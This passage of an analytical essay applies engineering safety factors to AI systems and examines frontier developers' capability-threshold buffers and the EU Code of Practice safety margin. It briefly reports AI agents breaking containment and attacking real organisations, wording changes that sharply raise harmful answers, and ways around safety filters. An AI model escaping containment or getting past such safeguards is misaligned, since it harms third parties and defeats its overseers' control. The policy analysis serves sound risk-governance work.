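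The designer also has to know how widely loads and capacities vary. Suppose the ratio of capacity to load follows a lognormal distribution, and s is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. To reach the reliability that the American bridge code aims for, the typical ratio has to be

safety factor = e^(3.5 × s)

The factor is 1.4 when s is 0.1 (a spread of about 10%), 5.8 when s is 0.5, and 33 when s is 1. So the factor of 1.5 for aircraft is useful only where the spread is as small as it is for aircraft. Server traffic on ordinary days may vary almost as little, but the effects of wording vary far more. In an extreme example from Angell and colleagues, rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer about 190,000-fold.

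AI developers can test to destruction more easily than aircraft makers can. Boeing had to break an expensive airframe, whereas a developer can damage thousands of copies of a model at little cost, as Peng and colleagues did when they looked for the edge of the safety basin. Load tests on servers are just as practical. Reproducing the conditions of use is harder, and Microsoft's tests on weaker machines failed to do it. Developers also can't test to the limit how much harm an agent could do on the open internet, because the test itself could cause that harm.

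Steel is nearly as strong a year after a test as it was on the day, and airlines inspect metal that weakens with use on a schedule. A model's capacity can change overnight, so a test result applies only to the version and configuration tested. Some AI products keep the same weights for months, and their measured margins remain useful as long as the rest of the system also stays the same.

AI systems most often violate the condition that failures be independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas a cracked beam usually weakens only one bridge. Shared flaws are why Waymo's cars all requested help in the same blackout. Separating systems restores some independence. After its outage, Microsoft announced that it would partition the gateway's capacity and shrink its failure zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

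### A buffer for each use

No AI use in the earlier sections meets every condition, but each meets enough to rule out some buffers and suggest others:

| AI use | Conditions it largely meets | Main conditions it fails | Suitable buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and remote workers | Measurable load, testable failure point | Known spread in emergencies, independence | Reserve for the largest shared event |
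| Data files with a fixed limit | Measurable load, testable failure point | Known spread, independence | Alarm far below the limit and a previous file to fall back on |
| Driver-assistance cameras | Measurable load, partly known weather, testable failure point | Stability after updates, independence | Operating range with separate factors |
| Fine-tuned or compressed models | Testable failure point | Known spread, stability | New measurement for every version |
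| Chatbots under varied wording | Spread partly known from records of use | Unit of load, stability, independence | Stricter limit in tests than in use |
| Agents with access to tools | Testable isolation | Unit of load, known spread, stability, independence | Safeguards that hold when any one fails |

Servers and remote workers are most like a power grid, but their reserve has to cover more than the loss of one server or one worker. The blackouts in Britain and San Francisco both show that it has to cover everything a single event can trigger. For Waymo, that event would be a citywide power cut on a busy evening, and for a chatbot service it could be the failure of a whole data centre.

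For cameras, separate factors like those in the bridge code make more sense than one overall factor. A designer could multiply the stopping distance by 1.2, because the physics of braking is well known, and divide the detection distance in fog by 2, because detection varies more. In the earlier example, where the software needs 90 metres to stop the car, the cameras would have to detect a stationary vehicle from 90 × 1.2 × 2 = 216 metres, which requires a visibility of about 400 metres.

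Test requests are only a substitute for real users' requests to a chatbot, much as animals are a substitute for people in toxicology tests. A company that tolerates one harmful answer in 10,000 in use could demand one in a million in tests, with a factor of 10 for the difference between test and real requests and another 10 for differences among users. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million test replies without a harmful one. Toxicologists can compare their factors with decades of data on animals and people, but no similar record exists for chatbots. The example from Angell and colleagues suggests that a factor of 100 would sometimes be far too small.

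A version of the N−1 rule can work for agents without a numerical measure of skill. A tester turns off one safeguard at a time, inside a second sealed environment, and checks that the others still contain the agent. In the Irregular tests, this exercise would have shown that almost no containment remained once the network isolation failed. It doesn't cover two safeguards failing together, so the tester also has to look for shared causes of failure.

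The bank buffer is a suitable model for deciding how quickly to update an AI system. Many software teams already use an *error budget*, a permitted amount of failure in each period. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team can release changes quickly until the budget runs out, then stops releasing new features and works on reliability. The restrictions could also tighten in steps as the budget shrinks, as they do when a bank's capital falls. A chatbot's budget would have to include bad answers as well as downtime, since the flattering version of GPT-4o stayed online while giving bad answers.

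### The case against larger buffers

Every buffer costs something, and beyond some point the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. By a standard result from inventory planning, an operator reaches that point when the chance of needing the last unit of capacity equals its cost divided by the harm of not having it. Suppose a server's hourly load is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a spare unit of capacity costs $1 an hour. If each missing unit does $200 of harm, the operator should accept a 0.5% chance of running short, which requires a capacity of about 86. If the harm is a hundred times as great, the best capacity is about 99, only 13 units more.

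This calculation is an argument against very large buffers only if the normal distribution describes extreme loads accurately. In a blackout or a surge of retries, the load could reach 150, which would exceed both capacities. Limiting the damage, for example by turning away some requests, is then often cheaper than building enough capacity for the worst hour.

Caution also accumulates when several people each add their own margin. If each of the toxicologists' two factors of 10 is large enough in 95% of cases, and the two uncertainties are independent and lognormal with a median of 1, a combined factor of about 26 is enough to cover 95% of cases. Multiplying the two factors to get 100 covers 99%. The extra protection may be worthwhile for a food additive that people can easily do without, but an unnecessarily strict limit on a medicine or a useful AI service can also do harm.

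Delaying a security patch is a serious risk. Another week of testing makes an outage less likely but leaves the flaw open. After one flaw found by an AI agent was disclosed, Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within seven. Yet attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most patches can therefore wait for proper testing, although nobody can be sure in advance which ones. The Observer column recommends setting patch deadlines by each system's importance, so that a payments platform and an internal reporting tool don't follow the same schedule.

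A precise number can also create false confidence. The factors of 1.5 and 100 both began partly as convention and became trustworthy through long use under fairly stable conditions. An AI developer who copies either number lacks that experience. The number can increase the risk if staff rely on it and stop looking for problems, or if managers treat the unused part of the buffer as waste and cut it, as Rasmussen's model predicts. A factor for an AI system should therefore come with the load it refers to, the version tested and an expiry date.

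## Safety buffers in AI developers' policies and the EU Code of Practice

Two AI developers, Anthropic in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, published a safety factor of 6 for their models' most dangerous abilities. Both had dropped the number by 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most of the large developers have signed, requires a safety margin but lets each company decide how large it should be.

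These rules concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* is the level at which such an ability makes a company's existing safeguards insufficient. In the first section's terms, the threshold is the capacity and the newest model's ability is the load. The load rises with every training run, and thorough tests take so long that a company can run them only at intervals. The company therefore has to set a warning level far enough below the threshold that a model just under the warning level in one test can't reach the threshold before the next.

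### The sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. In autumn 2023, Anthropic explained that it would not release a model that showed such abilities, or train more powerful ones, until certain safeguards were in place.

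Anthropic measured the distance to a threshold in *effective compute*, which is roughly the number of calculations that training the model would have taken if methods had not improved. Anthropic proposed estimating it from a general measure of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose that, with the old methods, every tenfold increase in compute reduces prediction error by 10%, and that a new model's error is 19% lower than its predecessor's. With the old methods, that reduction would have taken two tenfold increases (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or 100 times the compute. If the new model used only 30 times as much, better methods contributed the remaining factor of about 3.3.

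Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It aimed to set the alarm a factor of 6 below the level of concern. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar plan but a longer interval:

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 6 times |
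| Additional tests | Every three months | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Buffer between alarm and threshold | 6 times | 6 times |
| Growth still possible after the next test, in the worst case | 1.5 times | None |

The worst case is a model that falls just short of the alarm, at about one sixth of the threshold. By Anthropic's next test, it has grown fourfold to four sixths of the threshold, so it can grow by another factor of 1.5 before reaching the threshold while staff finish testing. Under Google DeepMind's plan, it has grown sixfold by the next test and is already at the threshold. A forum post from May 2024, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, describes Google DeepMind's buffer as "at least" sixfold, which would leave some room if the company set the alarm lower than it had to.

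The same arithmetic applies within a single training run. Suppose a run uses compute at a constant rate and would reach the threshold on day 90. It would then reach the alarm level, at one sixth of that compute, on day 15. If a test just before day 15 finds nothing and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in compute, that test falls on day 60, 30 days before the threshold. With a sixfold interval, it falls on day 90. But a half-trained model has not yet had all its fine-tuning, so a test can underestimate what it will be able to do. Anthropic intended its buffer to cover some of that error too.

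If a model triggered the warning tests and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume if a thorough analysis showed the tests had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company had to lock down access to the weights at once and consider deleting them. Google DeepMind would either pause development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

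### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

A buffer in effective compute lasts until a developer's models have grown by that factor:

duration in years = ln(buffer) / ln(growth per year)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 5 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If better algorithms also make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the buffer lasts about 8 months.

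| Compute growth per year | Algorithm improvement per year | Effective growth per year | Sixfold buffer lasts | Time left after a fourfold interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | None | 5 times | 13.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 9 times | 9 times | 81 times | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

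The last column shows how long a company has, in the worst case, to complete its tests and prepare its safeguards. In the second row that is less than two months, which may be enough to switch on an existing filter but is hardly enough to develop a new one.

The third row uses growth rates from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The fourth row doubles the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' growth in one year. Anthropic would treat such a doubling as one of the signs that AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. The doubling would also halve how long every buffer measured in effective compute lasts. To keep the original duration, a company would have to square the buffer's factor, from 6 to 36, and the alarm would then go off for many models that are still far from dangerous.

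### Ability that compute does not measure

A model can become more dangerous without any further training. If a company gives it a web browser, better prompts or a better way to plan long tasks, the model's prediction error on unseen text stays the same, and so does the effective compute estimated from that error. Fine-tuning can improve one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, far more than it raises estimated effective compute.

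In 2023, Anthropic counted an ability as part of a model if someone could bring it out with fine-tuning, tools and prompting that cost less than 1% of the model's training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means less than $1 million. Anthropic said this would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's safety training, so its tests had to measure what a model could do if it stopped refusing requests.

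The 1% rule covered only techniques that Anthropic knew about when it ran the test. The additional tests every three months were meant to catch later techniques. Suppose a new tool helps as much as a threefold increase in compute. A sixfold buffer then shrinks to twofold, and the next compute-based test, due after fourfold growth, comes too late. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it almost doubles in three months, so the additional test would come just before the remaining buffer ran out.

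That safeguard works only while the developer controls the model. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, outsiders can keep adding better tools for years, and the developer can no longer restrict the model in response to a bad test result.

Defining a buffer in compute also requires a forecast of how test scores will rise with compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it completes half of a set of test tasks. If the odds of success rise in proportion to effective compute, a model with one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach that level has odds of 1 to 6. It completes about 14% of the tasks, so the alarm should be set at that score. If the odds rise with the square of effective compute, the same model has odds of 1 to 36, and the alarm should be set at about 2.7%.

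A company that wrongly makes the first assumption and sets its alarm at 14% has a real buffer of about 2.4 (√6). That is less than the fourfold interval between Anthropic's tests, so a model could pass one test without triggering the alarm and exceed the threshold by the next.

### What replaced the number

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to its changelog, the science of testing models was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and estimate informally how further training and research would change its results.

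The company kept the fourfold interval in effective compute but extended the three-month interval to six months, because quarterly tests had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Better tests are valuable, since a poor test can hide an error larger than the buffer. But in the example of the new tool, effective compute would grow almost fourfold in six months, and the model would pass the threshold before the next test.

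On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The version in effect from 8 July 2026 describes thresholds in words and calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because Anthropic believes it can't specify in advance which tests will establish whether it is. Anthropic promises a *Risk Report* on its models every three to six months, in addition to the documents that accompany each new model. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it internally uses a model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

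Outsiders can easily check a calendar-based schedule, but the amount of progress between two reports varies. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute triples in six months. At the doubled rate, it grows ninefold in the same period, which is more than the entire old buffer. The extra analyses are supposed to cover large gains between reports, but the company decides when a model is significantly more capable.

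Anthropic changed the consequences of an alarm more than it changed the schedule. In 2025, it still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations by itself.

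A safety buffer gives a company time to act, but under Anthropic's policy, what it does with that time depends partly on its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing".

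Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps a buffer but does not state its size. Its *alert thresholds* are meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move these thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

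Moving a warning threshold after a model has crossed it is reasonable if the test was too easy. But such changes can also shrink the safety buffer a little at a time, as Rasmussen's model predicts for organisations under commercial pressure. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the same adjustment, but the company had to change the published policy before training could continue.

Google DeepMind requires the full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, with lighter checks during development. For abilities that outsiders could misuse, its framework requires measures such as monitoring and safety training only for external release. The breaches in the Irregular tests show why internal use matters too, since some of the models that attacked real organisations were still unreleased.

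The 2026 framework is stricter in one respect, because it adds *tracked capability levels* for significant risks that may arise below the critical levels, for example in biology and chemistry. These work somewhat like an early warning, but each also has its own safeguards.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

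Under the Code, a company divides each main risk into measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant text, gives two requirements for this margin. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and it must take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

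| Area | Example in the Code | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Load rises |
| Assessments | Tests fail to bring out everything the model can do | Load was higher than measured |
| Safeguards | Someone gets around them or turns them off | Capacity falls |

A single factor can cover both growth before the next assessment and tests that understate ability. A company that expects fourfold growth and believes its tests could understate ability by a factor of 2 needs a buffer of 8, so the old factor of 6 would be too small.

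Safeguards don't fit into that calculation, because their failure can't naturally be expressed as an amount of compute. If a model is safe only because a filter blocks dangerous requests, a reliable way around the filter can remove the safety margin in a day, however capable the model is. The Code improves on the 2023 policy by naming this uncertainty separately, but it gives no method for combining the three uncertainties.

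The Code also doesn't require companies to state their margin as a number. They may express a risk as a probability, a score or a phrase such as "unlikely", so they could presumably describe a margin in words too, as long as they give the details and justify them.

The Code is more specific about what companies must do around the margin. A company may proceed with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and it must act if it can foresee that they soon won't be. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at set points, which it can define by time, training compute, the compute the model uses while answering, or the tools and access the model receives. These options cover most of the gains in ability that effective compute doesn't measure.

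Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Together, the conditions and the estimate indicate roughly when the margin might stop being justified.

### Who signed and what the Commission can enforce

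The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the safety margin. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

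Many signatories will never have to calculate a margin, because the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed the limit of 10²⁵ calculations, and urged the Commission to update that limit so that its staff could concentrate on the most advanced models.

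The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began a year later. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers also apply to Meta, which hasn't signed the Code. Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but it can show by other means that it does so. The margin appears in the voluntary Code, so the Commission can hold signatories to it more directly than it can hold Meta.

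Enforcement will depend on who decides what "appropriate" means. To challenge a margin, the AI Office needs people who can judge a company's tests and forecasts. The chairs called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They proposed reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it will grow 225-fold in the two years between reviews, enough to use up a sixfold buffer three times.

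### Protections switched on as a precaution

Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold buffer when it first faced a model that might need ASL-3 protections. On 22 May 2025 it switched them on for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. The protections include separate programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

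This kind of rule creates a buffer whose size depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose a test estimates how far a model is from the threshold, with a typical error (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) of a factor of 3. To be 95% confident that the model is still below the threshold, a company has to act once the estimate comes within 1.645 standard deviations of the threshold, which is a factor of 3^1.645, or about 6. With a typical error of a factor of 2, the buffer shrinks to a factor of about 3.

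So the company acts earlier when it knows less, which a fixed factor can't achieve. But the rule covers only the error in the current test, so the company has to add a further factor for growth before the next one. It also has to decide how much confidence counts as ruling something out, and an overconfident company would have a very small buffer without noticing.

The activation of ASL-3 was a success in that the safeguards were ready before anyone had shown they were necessary. But eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had changed the standard so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the relevant threats required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a way around the safeguards than from theft. That may be right, but a company can make a rule easier to satisfy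 by lowering the required protection as well as by changing the threshold that triggers it, so outsiders have to monitor both.

OpenAI went through a similar process with cyberattacks in 2026. On 5 February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber risk, also as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. It began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

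The stricter controls came 25 days before the declaration and 27 days before the release, so the precaution served its purpose for outside users. It is less clear that it served its purpose for OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model it requires them during development too. Astra already existed by 7 August, so protecting its development would have required a warning about an earlier model or partway through training. OpenAI's staff may have had doubts before they announced them, but its models had also attacked Hugging Face in July, before the company had classed any model as Critical.

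OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in only about seven months. A company that ran full tests every six months would have had just one chance to notice the change.

### Flexible margins or fixed numbers

Developers give three main reasons for keeping their margins flexible. Anthropic says that methods become outdated as research advances, and that a fixed list of tests can miss new risks or raise needless alarms. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still young. The third reason, also from Anthropic, is competition, and it concerns what a company does after an alarm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

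The argument from competition is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a company can't publish the size of its margin. A company could say that a model is probably within a factor of 3 of a threshold and explain why it is continuing anyway. Anthropic has promised something close to this. It must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose them too.

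Supporters of numerical thresholds want a limit that a company can't reinterpret when it becomes inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests defining thresholds by the yearly probability of serious harm before safeguards, with the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than the ASL-4 one. If ASL-4 began at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million.

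Risk is a better unit for safety buffers than compute because tools, prompts and fine-tuning all affect it, but it is much harder to measure. No company has the data to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000, so any estimate would rely on expert judgement. A company under pressure could change that judgement as easily as it could change the wording of its policy.

The sixfold buffer, by contrast, let anyone calculate whether a company had tested on time, but the factor may have had little to do with the real distance to danger. Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't justify 6 rather than 3 or 20, but dropping the number removed a prediction that outsiders could have compared with later results.

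A company can keep that advantage without committing to a fixed number. With each assessment, it could publish its estimate of the margin, the growth rate it assumes and the date by which it expects the margin to run out. If it predicts eight months and a model reaches the threshold after four, the next margin has to be larger. The Code already calls for most of this information and states that the margin should take into account the accuracy of earlier assessments. But companies send the details to the AI Office, which must keep confidential information secret, so for now the Office can check such predictions more easily than the public can.
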